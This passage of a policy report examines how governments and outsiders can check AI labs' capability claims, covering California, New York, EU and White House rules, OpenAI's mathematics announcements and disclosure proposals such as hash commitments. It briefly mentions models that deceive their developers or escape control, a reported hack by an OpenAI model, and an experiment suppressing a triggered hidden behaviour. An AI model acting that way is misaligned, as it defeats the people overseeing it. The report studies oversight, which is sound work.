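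Fist and Khan think the commercial risk is manageable because the leading companies probably already understand one another's general technical metrics. Anthropic evidently disagrees about some of its data, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The two positions are compatible if the method behind a speed-up is sensitive but its size is not. A lab could also publish the date on which an internal model first matched its best public one. That would give forecasters the value of *d* for the hidden-lead calculation without revealing the lab's method to rivals.

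## Whether governments can verify what labs claim

Fist and Khan would leave much disclosure voluntary. Several governments now require some of it by law. But legislators wrote those laws to manage catastrophic risks, so a lab doesn't have to prove that its model scored 98% on a benchmark or solved a hundred open problems. Of the main authorities that deal with the leading labs, only the European Commission has the legal power to test a model itself, and it is doubtful whether that power covers a model the lab hasn't released.

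### The main rules in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most to the leading labs. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), copies most of it. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

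| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Signed, but not binding |
| Main trigger | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Same as California | Placing a model on the EU market | Calendar dates |
| Deadline | Public report by the day of deployment; internal-use summaries every three months | Same as California | Notification within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold; safety report by market placement, with a short extension in some cases | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; further steps in January 2027 |
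| Who receives it | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | Mainly the Commission's AI Office | The auditor each company hires |
| Can the authority test the model? | No | No | Yes | Only if the lab agrees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

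Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

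When a company deploys such a model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Smaller developers must publish the basic facts too, although California's penalty clause covers only large developers.

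The maximum fines in California and New York are small for companies of this size. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone, more than California could fine it for one violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's limits were originally ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until an amendment lowered them. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

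Neither state law lets officials run the model or repeat the lab's tests. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its safety framework, the document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A similar law in Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

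In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while officials gain ways to check what they are told. Singer and colleagues argue that this will produce evidence for better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasonable for a first law. But so far California has relied on companies' disclosures much more than it has checked them, and Singer and colleagues want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

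The EU has much stronger powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines since 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information, even if its model turns out to be safe.

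The European Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has received don't settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a serious risk. It can also bring in independent experts, under arrangements it set out in a 2026 regulation. But it may not have enough staff to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

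The US federal government relies on labs agreeing to have their models reviewed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a process for officials to vet the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that labs could choose whether to take part. The details of the process were confidential, and in September a group of organisations asked the president to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without those details, outsiders couldn't tell what passing the review required.

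The accord followed three weeks later. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented it as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Officials and the six companies did not agree on dates for the accord until 3 December. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, but Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

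A good auditor could check a lab's claims without exposing its secrets, as Brundage and colleagues have argued. The accord's auditors have the narrower job of monitoring safety. None of the announced deadlines requires them to check a benchmark score before the company publishes it.

### When the duties begin

Under the texts, a lab does not have to disclose anything publicly until it releases a model, but some confidential duties start earlier.

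Under both state laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A lab can therefore let METR test a model for months without having to publish a report. It also doesn't have to publish one when it announces a result or releases proofs the model wrote, because readers get only the model's output.

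The EU's main duties likewise apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. One of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, suggests that purely internal use is normally exempt too, as long as it isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A lab that relies on an unreleased model to build or run its products might not qualify for this exemption. This could become important, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

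The exceptions are worth going through, because they are what a government could actually use to learn about an unreleased model.

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. New York will have the same rule, except that its office must approve any other schedule. In both states the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The requirement applies to "any assessment", with no provision for a lab that hasn't made one. However, a lab's published framework has to describe how it assesses internal use, and a large developer can be fined for not following its framework.

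California and New York both require developers to report critical safety incidents, whether or not the model is public. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident, and New York will give it 72 hours. The definition is narrow and covers, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the definition did not cover a hack by an OpenAI model, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

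New York will also prohibit a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do. The new office will have the power to write further reporting rules, so it could ask for more information.

In the EU, a provider developing one of the most advanced models has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold for that group, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code's safety chapter also calls for evaluation throughout a model's life, including before release. A signatory that follows it will therefore have test results for an unreleased model, but it doesn't have to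 give the AI Office the full safety report until it puts the model on the market.

These duties depend on a model's release or internal use, an incident, the size of the training run or scheduled dates, not on whether a lab has made a claim.

### OpenAI's post of 21 September

OpenAI's claim to have solved more than 100 open problems is a good test of the rules because it came without proofs and concerned an unreleased model.

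SB 53 was in force on the day of the post, and OpenAI is large enough to face its full requirements. OpenAI hasn't published the amount of computing used to train the model, but a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra very probably exceeded the law's threshold. OpenAI still didn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hadn't deployed the model. But its staff were using the model on a huge scale, so any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use belonged in OpenAI's next summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may have received that summary within weeks, but the public can't find out whether it did, and the summary wouldn't have had to mention mathematics.

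The Commission may have known about the model before the post. OpenAI began training on 28 August. If OpenAI already knew that the model would pass the EU threshold and planned to sell it in Europe, it had until 11 September to notify the Commission. It might not have needed to notify it if it considered the model another version of one it had already reported. Either notification would concern the size of the training run, and OpenAI had not found all of its results by 11 September.

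On 21 September, the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect and the accord did not exist, so OpenAI appears to have had no legal duty to show anyone the proofs, the prompts or the failed attempts.

Releasing the model that day would have made little difference. California would have required OpenAI to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, but not a list of the solved problems. OpenAI would also have had to keep technical documents for the AI Office describing its evaluations of the model and their results. The Commission could then have requested these documents and compared them with the claims in OpenAI's launch post. That check would be private, and it is the closest any of the four comes to verifying a capability claim.

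Officials have good reason to care what the claim implies about the model, even though mathematicians are better at checking the theorems. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the new model was stronger and had no system card. A cybersecurity agency that read the post would have wanted OpenAI's latest risk assessment that week, and a quarterly summary to a Californian emergency office is a poor substitute.

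Governments learn most about unreleased models when labs voluntarily give them access. The UK's AISI tested Astra before release, although no law entitled it to. This arrangement can work well, but a lab that is free to refuse testing can also decide when it happens and how long it lasts.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the promises made in Seoul

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 showed how hard it is to enforce a voluntary promise or even agree on whether a company has broken one.

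At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, and to be publicly transparent about how they did so, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets of disproportionate value. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in the assessments. The commitments set no deadline for disclosing any of this after a release.

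Google had also joined an earlier, more specific set of commitments at the White House in 2023. Companies agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new public release of a model more powerful than those then available. But these commitments also set no deadline for the reports.

Google's model card came out three weeks after the model's launch on 25 March and was only six pages long. A Google executive told TechCrunch in early April that the company hadn't published a card because the release was "experimental", and that the card would come once the model was ready for general use. By then Google had opened the model to all users of its free Gemini app.

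In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) named the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. The signatories argued that Google couldn't escape its obligations by calling a publicly available model experimental, and they wanted the company to adopt a sensible definition of deployment.

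Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous safety checks and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also told Time that it had given AISI the model only after the March release.

Google's reading of the Seoul text is defensible. It says it tested the model before release, and it eventually published the results. The commitments didn't require it to give AISI early access. The lawmakers have a better case about the purpose of the commitments, because people were using the model for weeks before they could read anything about its risks. Both sides could claim to be right because the commitments set no deadline, didn't define a release and appointed nobody to settle disputes. Google received some bad publicity but no other penalty.

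SB 53 would settle most of this argument today, because a model that anyone can use through a free app is available to third parties, whatever the company calls it. Had the law been in force, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its risk assessments by 25 March, and California could have sought up to $1 million for each violation. The law also makes it harder to skip a report by saying a model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because it defines frontier models by computing power, not by how the company ranks its products. A short model card might still comply, since the law requires only summaries.

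The EU would have been slower, because models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act.

It's too early to credit California with ending late system cards, because Google, OpenAI and xAI had each published at least one same-day card before SB 53 took effect. The law may at least discourage labs from publishing cards late again.

### Laws against misleading claims

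Older laws fill part of the gap because they apply to what a company says about its product, regardless of when it releases the product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. Its long-standing policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when they make it. This is close to what the mathematicians want, except that the company only has to hold the evidence, not publish it.

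The FTC, for example, challenged an accuracy claim by Workado, a small American company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a complaint it announced in April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent tests had found an accuracy of only 53% on general text. According to the FTC, Workado had promoted the tool for many kinds of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, although the tool's developer had trained the underlying model to work well only on academic writing.

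Workado settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine. The August 2025 final order prohibits it from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the case.

A case against a frontier lab would usually be harder to prove. OpenAI could defend its claim that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath by pointing to the lower score it published alongside. Meta's claim to second place on LMArena is a little closer to Workado's 98% claim, because customers couldn't download the version that was ranked, but Meta had mentioned that this version was experimental. Regulators would have to show that a lab's claim misled customers about something that mattered to their decision.

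American securities law separately protects investors by prohibiting false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with the sale of shares, by private as well as listed companies. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the version in question needed human help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

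That dispute was about hidden human work, which is also the usual complaint about AI proofs. If a lab told investors that a model had worked alone when staff had supplied the main ideas, the SEC could demand the logs and question the staff, whether or not the model was public. Such an investigation may be the only way for an American authority to make a lab hand over the records behind an announcement. But it happens after the announcement, and usually only once somebody suspects that the claim is false. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's September claim was false, and the company published far more than 100 results in October.

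These laws also work better against precise claims than vague ones. American courts generally treat vague praise as "puffery", which no reasonable buyer would take as fact. Musk's description of Grok 4 as "better than Ph.D. level" might count as puffery, but a stated benchmark score wouldn't. A lab may therefore run less legal risk by giving less detail, even though outside checkers need more.

State officials can act too. New York expanded its attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices this year, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act separately ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These bans apply whether or not a model has been deployed. A lab could break California's law as soon as it falsely announced that an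 unreleased model posed no danger, but not by falsely announcing that the model had proved a theorem.

### What pending bills would change

A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373* (2026), would make risk statements easier to check. Large developers would have to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would get unredacted documents, report on whether the company had followed its safety framework, and compare its own findings with what the company had told the public and officials about catastrophic risk. The company couldn't make payment depend on the result, and from 2029 it could use only state-accredited verifiers.

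The verifier would have 60 days after completing its report to publish a summary. A misleading statement made just after one yearly report could therefore stand for about 14 months before the public learned of the next verifier's opinion. The bill would cover capability claims only if they bore on catastrophic risk. The Assembly's version went to a committee on 29 July and hasn't moved since, according to FastDemocracy's *A 11636* (2026).

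California is considering a larger change. In November, officials recommended that the state set its own safety standards and require independent testing during training and development as well as at deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Safety testing, at least, would then no longer depend on a model's release. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law. The governor has already signed two bills that could supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

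Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so officials could see the evidence before the public got the model, though not necessarily before the lab announced its capabilities. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They could observe an unreleased model while the lab was using it privately, and would be well placed to tell whether an announcement like OpenAI's was accurate on the day it appeared. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

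## Disclosure rules that could shorten the gaps

A lab could adopt most of the rules outsiders have proposed without waiting for any of those bills to pass. The important details of each rule are who has to do what by when, and whether a lab could comply without telling outsiders much. The most complete set of rules for scientific results comes from AGMAI.

### AGMAI's norms and OpenAI's October release

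AGMAI's advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician does, AGMAI recommends that they follow the field's usual practice by posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody does, the lab should search the literature, credit earlier ideas, including any that its model rediscovered independently, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper.

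The lab should then deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. With each result, it should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should formalise the proofs as far as possible and state how much it has formalised. A lab that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its model failed to solve. AGMAI also wants labs to help pay for the work of understanding the proofs, and wants existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money.

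OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week after this advice came out.

| What AGMAI asks for | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to earlier work, and readable papers | Released the papers and promised better citations and writing in future releases | Partly |
| A repository outside the lab's control | Used its own GitHub repository | No |
| A permanent identifier and a record of changes | Set rules for citing and revising papers, and kept a public change history | Partly |
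| The model's name | Called it an "internal frontier model" | No |
| Prompts for each result | Published them for ten proofs | Partly |
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries | Partly |
| Time and cost for each result | Gave an average, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly |
| Formal proofs where possible, with their status | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% and promised more | Yes |
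| The number of failures, and how the lab chose the problems | Gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000, but no account in its announcement of how it chose them | Partly |
| Funding for human understanding, allocated by independent bodies | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly |

The 42% is the share of manuscripts whose main results were formalised. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, puts this at 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals. Leech and colleagues added on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

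A week was long enough to copy out the prompts for more than 700 papers, since most results had only one prompt, though it was little time to improve the papers' citations and writing.

The count of failures was the biggest improvement on the August release, because it makes the cost figures far more useful. Leech and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro is worth between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, trying 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 families of results. In August, even the price of the successes was unclear, because Willison (2026) took OpenAI's figure of $2,000 as the limit for each solution, while other readers took it as the total for all ten.

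An average can also mislead. Leech and colleagues guessed that the theorem about the Riemann zeta function had taken far more than three hours, because OpenAI had listed it as an exception to the standard procedure. But the exception OpenAI described was that a person had edited the write-up, so the guess may be wrong. Disclosing how long each result took would have settled the question.

OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, and the change history let outsiders count the withdrawals and repairs within days. But a repository's owner can delete it or rewrite its history, so this record is reliable only while OpenAI behaves well. An independent host would remove that risk. OpenAI wrote that it was still looking at community-hosted alternatives. Harvard CMSA's summit report recommends that mathematicians build connected, curated repositories, which could provide such a host.

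AGMAI's norms are weakest on timing. They call for results "as soon as possible" and deposits "in a timely manner", but set no deadline in days. OpenAI waited 15 days after its September claim and could have argued that 50 days was timely too. The norms are also voluntary, but journals and repositories could partly enforce them by refusing AI-generated papers that omit the model's name, the prompts or the cost.

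The Harvard report instead suggests reducing the reward for being first. It argues that mathematicians will have to stop placing the most value on the first proof of a result, particularly when AI can produce one with little work, and give more credit for explaining it. If they did, a lab would gain less by announcing before its papers were ready.

### Standard forms for test results

STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues used to grade three labs' safety reports, covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and described it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). The lab fills in a three-page template and includes the answers in its report on the model, so readers get the test settings sooner if the report is on time.

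Several of STREAM's questions would have exposed problems in earlier system cards. It asks for the exact version of the model the lab tested, which OpenAI's o1 card should have made clear. It asks for the number of test items, which outsiders needed in order to tell whether the changes in GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate were due to chance. It also asks what results would have proved the lab's conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. Those two answers would give outsiders a much better chance of working out whether late evidence affected a release decision.

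McCaslin and colleagues argue that a clear template saves time because the many teams involved in a report no longer have to work out what to include. This is their reply to the possible objection that labs write these reports on tight commercial schedules. They also recommend that labs show any details that could help someone make a weapon to an independent body, such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body in the report.

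STREAM measures how well a lab reports a test, not how good the test is, so a lab could run an easy test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to cybersecurity and other areas.

Labs can also leave forms blank. To address this, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that fills in most of the form from material already online. It gathers scores from leaderboards, papers and companies, matches different names for the same model, and marks what is missing. For example, a reader can trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the MATH benchmark to its accuracy on the advanced questions in one 500-question version of the benchmark.

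The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the records, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or maximum answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

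The framework behind the cards also calls for evaluators to log their test runs. If every entry had a date and a model version, the log would be a timeline of runs and results, and anyone looking up o3 could have seen that its December and April scores belonged to different versions. But a card can't include a run the lab never mentioned. Reuel and colleagues left promises made before a test to separate registration systems because they didn't want to burden evaluators with fields that nobody would fill in.

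### Logs of revised scores

When OpenAI changed Astra's scores on launch day, Forlini had to compare archived copies of a web page to find out. A public log of score changes would have made this unnecessary. For each change, the lab would record the old score, the new score, the time and the reason, and leave earlier entries in place.

This is probably the cheapest rule of all. OpenAI already keeps a change log for Astra's system card and another for its mathematics papers.

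A lab could still change a number without logging it, but outside archives would reveal the change. A lab could also give a reason as vague as "updated evaluation", so labs should have to log the settings behind both the old and new figures, including the effort level and the number of questions.

### Outside tests before the announcement

OpenAI's unit-distance proof set a useful precedent. The mathematicians who checked it before the announcement worked together without the company's direct involvement, according to Scientific American.

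A disclosure rule could require a lab to give an outside tester its model some weeks before announcing it. The tester would publish its own report on the day of the announcement, which would eliminate the lag between the lab's claim and an independent test.

The delay and expense need not be large. On its benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Testing a model on 100 such problems would cost at most $30,000 in computing and could finish in three days if the attempts ran at the same time. Epoch lists extra attempts separately and doesn't count them towards a model's score, so a lucky result from a larger budget can't raise it. A budget that small wouldn't be enough to confirm the Navier–Stokes claim, though.

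Publishing proofs quickly also makes later models harder to test. Epoch notes that a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Each proof a lab releases therefore leaves one fewer unsolved problem for a clean test. That isn't a good reason to withhold proofs, but testers will need a steady supply of new problems.

A lab could get round the rule by choosing a friendly tester, giving it only a few days or later releasing a different version of the model. The public release of o3 differed from the version whose scores the ARC Prize Foundation had measured. The tester should therefore have the right to publish whatever it finds, name the version it tested and repeat the test on the public model soon after release.

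It helps if the tester also chooses the problems. Any agreement with a tester should require the lab to save the full logs from the start, because nobody can recreate missing transcripts afterwards, as OpenAI's First Proof entry showed.

### Small copies of large models

Outsiders could study a lab's technology without access to its best model if the lab released a smaller, related model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring labs to publish the weights of such an "analog" model, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, within one to three months of deploying a frontier model. The lab would train the analog on the same data as the larger model and then teach it to imitate that model (distillation). It would also publish a model card, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation.

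The proposal puts the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Most of this, $70,053, pays for the initial training. Under the size limits, such an analog could represent a frontier model with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

All four authors work at Martian, an AI company. They expect labs to object that analogs would reveal trade secrets, help attackers, add paperwork and take away customers. They answer that the size limit makes an analog too weak to compete with the original, and that the delay gives labs time to check it for dangers. Their answer on trade secrets is the least convincing, because a rival could learn something about a lab's data and methods by studying the analog's weights.

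The case for analogs depends on whether safety techniques that work on a small model also work on a large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers developed a method to suppress a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. In the larger models, the behaviour fell from nearly 100% of triggered cases to under 5%. This is encouraging, but those models were only three to six times the size of the small one. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog, and Upadhyay and colleagues warn that some behaviours may appear only at the largest scale.

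Analogs would do little to verify capability claims. They are designed to lack the original's full abilities, so if an analog failed to prove a theorem, outsiders still wouldn't know whether the large model had proved it. The deadline also runs from deployment. OpenAI would have had to publicly release an analog of GPT-6 Astra by 3 December at the latest, but it wouldn't have had to release one for its mathematics model unless it had deployed that model.

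### Fixed deadlines

Security researchers have long experience announcing discoveries before it is safe to explain them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. In 2025 the team also began publicly announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product has the flaw and when the 90 days end. These early notices don't include instructions for an attack.

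On the day it announces a capability, a lab could list the evidence it is withholding, with a reason and a publication date for each item, and then release whatever it has when each date arrives. A 30-day limit on system cards would have allowed the delays for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would have required OpenAI to produce a card for GPT-4.1.

Such deadlines are harder to enforce on AI labs because a lab that makes a capability claim holds all the evidence, and nobody else can publish it when the deadline passes. Project Zero holds the information itself, so it can publish even if the software's maker would prefer more time. A lab could deposit the material with an independent repository on the day of the claim, with instructions to release it at the deadline. Any extension would need the agreement of an outside body, which would publish its reasons.

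Developers may also wait until a deadline is close before disclosing. The developers of AlphaFold 3 promised to release their code within six months and used nearly all of that time. Short limits make sense for material that already exists, such as prompts and test settings, and longer ones only where someone has to fix a flaw or build a safeguard first.

### Hash commitments

A lab that isn't ready to publish a document can still prove later that it had the document on a certain date. It does this with a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code. The steps are:

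1. The lab writes the document, *m*. It might contain a proof, a set of test scores or a description of a software flaw.
2. It picks a long random number, *r*, of a fixed length.
3. It joins the two and computes the code *c* = H(*r*‖*m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. It publishes *c* somewhere with a date it can't alter, such as a newspaper or an independent register.
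5. When it is ready, it publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can compute H(*r*‖*m*) and check that the answer is *c*.

The random number keeps the document secret until step 5. Suppose the lab left out the number and committed to a sentence saying which of 1,000 famous problems its model had solved, and whether the answer was yes or no. A rival that knew the wording could hash all 2,000 possible sentences and find the match in well under a second. With a 256-bit random number, the rival would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each sentence.

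If the codes match, *m* existed by the date the lab published *c*, provided that nobody can find two inputs with the same code. The match doesn't show that a model wrote *m*, or that *m* is true, since a lab can commit to a false proof as easily as a correct one. It also doesn't show who wrote *m*, because someone else could copy *c* and post it as their own, so authors should put their names inside the document.

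OpenAI could have used the method on 21 September by publishing a commitment to its drafts along with its claim to have solved more than 100 problems. On 6 October, mathematicians could then have confirmed which of the results OpenAI already had when it made the claim.

Commitments have a serious loophole because whoever makes them can choose which ones to reveal. Someone who wants to look like a brilliant forecaster can take ten yes-or-no questions, publish commitments to all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, using a different name for each, and later reveal only the correct set. Similarly, a lab could commit to 100 draft proofs, find that 90 are wrong and reveal only the other ten. Every commitment it revealed would be genuine, but readers would think the model was far more reliable than it is.

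The remedy is to make the lab commit to all its documents at once, which it can do with a Merkle tree. The lab hashes each document with its own random number, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until only one code is left. It publishes that code and the number of documents. To open a document, it reveals the document, its random number and one neighbouring code from each level of the tree, or 12 codes for a set of 4,000 documents. The lab has to open every document by a fixed date, and outsiders count any that stay closed as failures.

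A dishonest lab could still test problems in private and commit only to the ones it had solved. Committing to the list of problems before the model starts work would help, but nobody could be sure the lab hadn't tried them earlier. The only reliable solution is for outsiders to supply problems the lab hasn't seen. First Proof did this, and its organisers also used a method similar to a hash commitment for their own answers. According to The Sociable, they encrypted the answers and revealed them on a set date.

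Anthropic used hash commitments for some of the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. Its 135-day limit for releasing the details ended by 20 August for flaws it had reported by 7 April. Once Anthropic opens a commitment, outsiders can confirm that the company had described the flaw by April, but they still have to test whether the flaw is real. The commitments covered only flaws Anthropic selected, so they can't confirm the total number it claimed.

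### Cost, security and competition

Labs can reasonably object that formalising every proof or writing readable papers takes too much work, and AGMAI allows for this by asking labs only to do their best. The objection is weaker for publishing prompts, settings and logs, which the lab already has or can save automatically. A start-up would find outside tests and analogs harder to afford than OpenAI would, so rules that require large payments should apply only to the biggest companies.

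A fixed publication date would be a mistake for a dangerous biological method, because it may always be dangerous. An outside body can instead hold the details permanently and confirm the lab's conclusion.

A lab may put itself at a competitive disadvantage if it is the only one to report its failures. After OpenAI published its October count, Leech and colleagues called the result "insanely impressive" but compared its success rate unfavourably with an earlier one. A rival that published only its successes would have avoided the comparison. Labs would lose less by reporting failures if they all agreed to start at the same time.

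A commitment could also alert rivals, since a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. A lab can reduce this risk by publishing commitments without naming their subjects, and by doing so on a regular schedule, even when it has nothing important to protect.

### A minimum package for three kinds of claim

The package below allows early announcements and requires little that a lab doesn't already have. The 30-day limit is a judgement call. It is longer than the 22 and 23 days that Google and OpenAI took to publish late system cards, and twice as long as OpenAI waited before releasing its mathematics.

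| | Benchmark score | Scientific result | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the claim | Exact model version, harness, effort level, number of questions and attempts, margin of error, and the score in the standard harness if there is one | The artefact, or a precise list of results with a hash commitment and a release date | A general description of the ability, the safeguards in place, and a statement from an outside body that has seen the evidence |
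| Within 30 days | Raw answers to an independent tester | All remaining artefacts, plus prompts, reasoning summaries, human help, time, cost and failures, in an independent repository | A full report to the outside body, and a public version without the dangerous details |
| Later | A new test within 30 days of public release, and a permanent log of changes | Corrections in the same repository | Details of software flaws after a fix, or within 135 days unless the outside body publicly agrees to a delay |
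| What may stay private | Test questions and training methods | Weights and training methods | Weights, training methods and any instructions that would remain dangerous |

When a lab announces a benchmark score, retesting the model after release matters most to customers, because they may get a different version from the one announced. The lab should give the model's raw answers to a tester rather than publish them, because publishing them could put the test questions into future models' training data.

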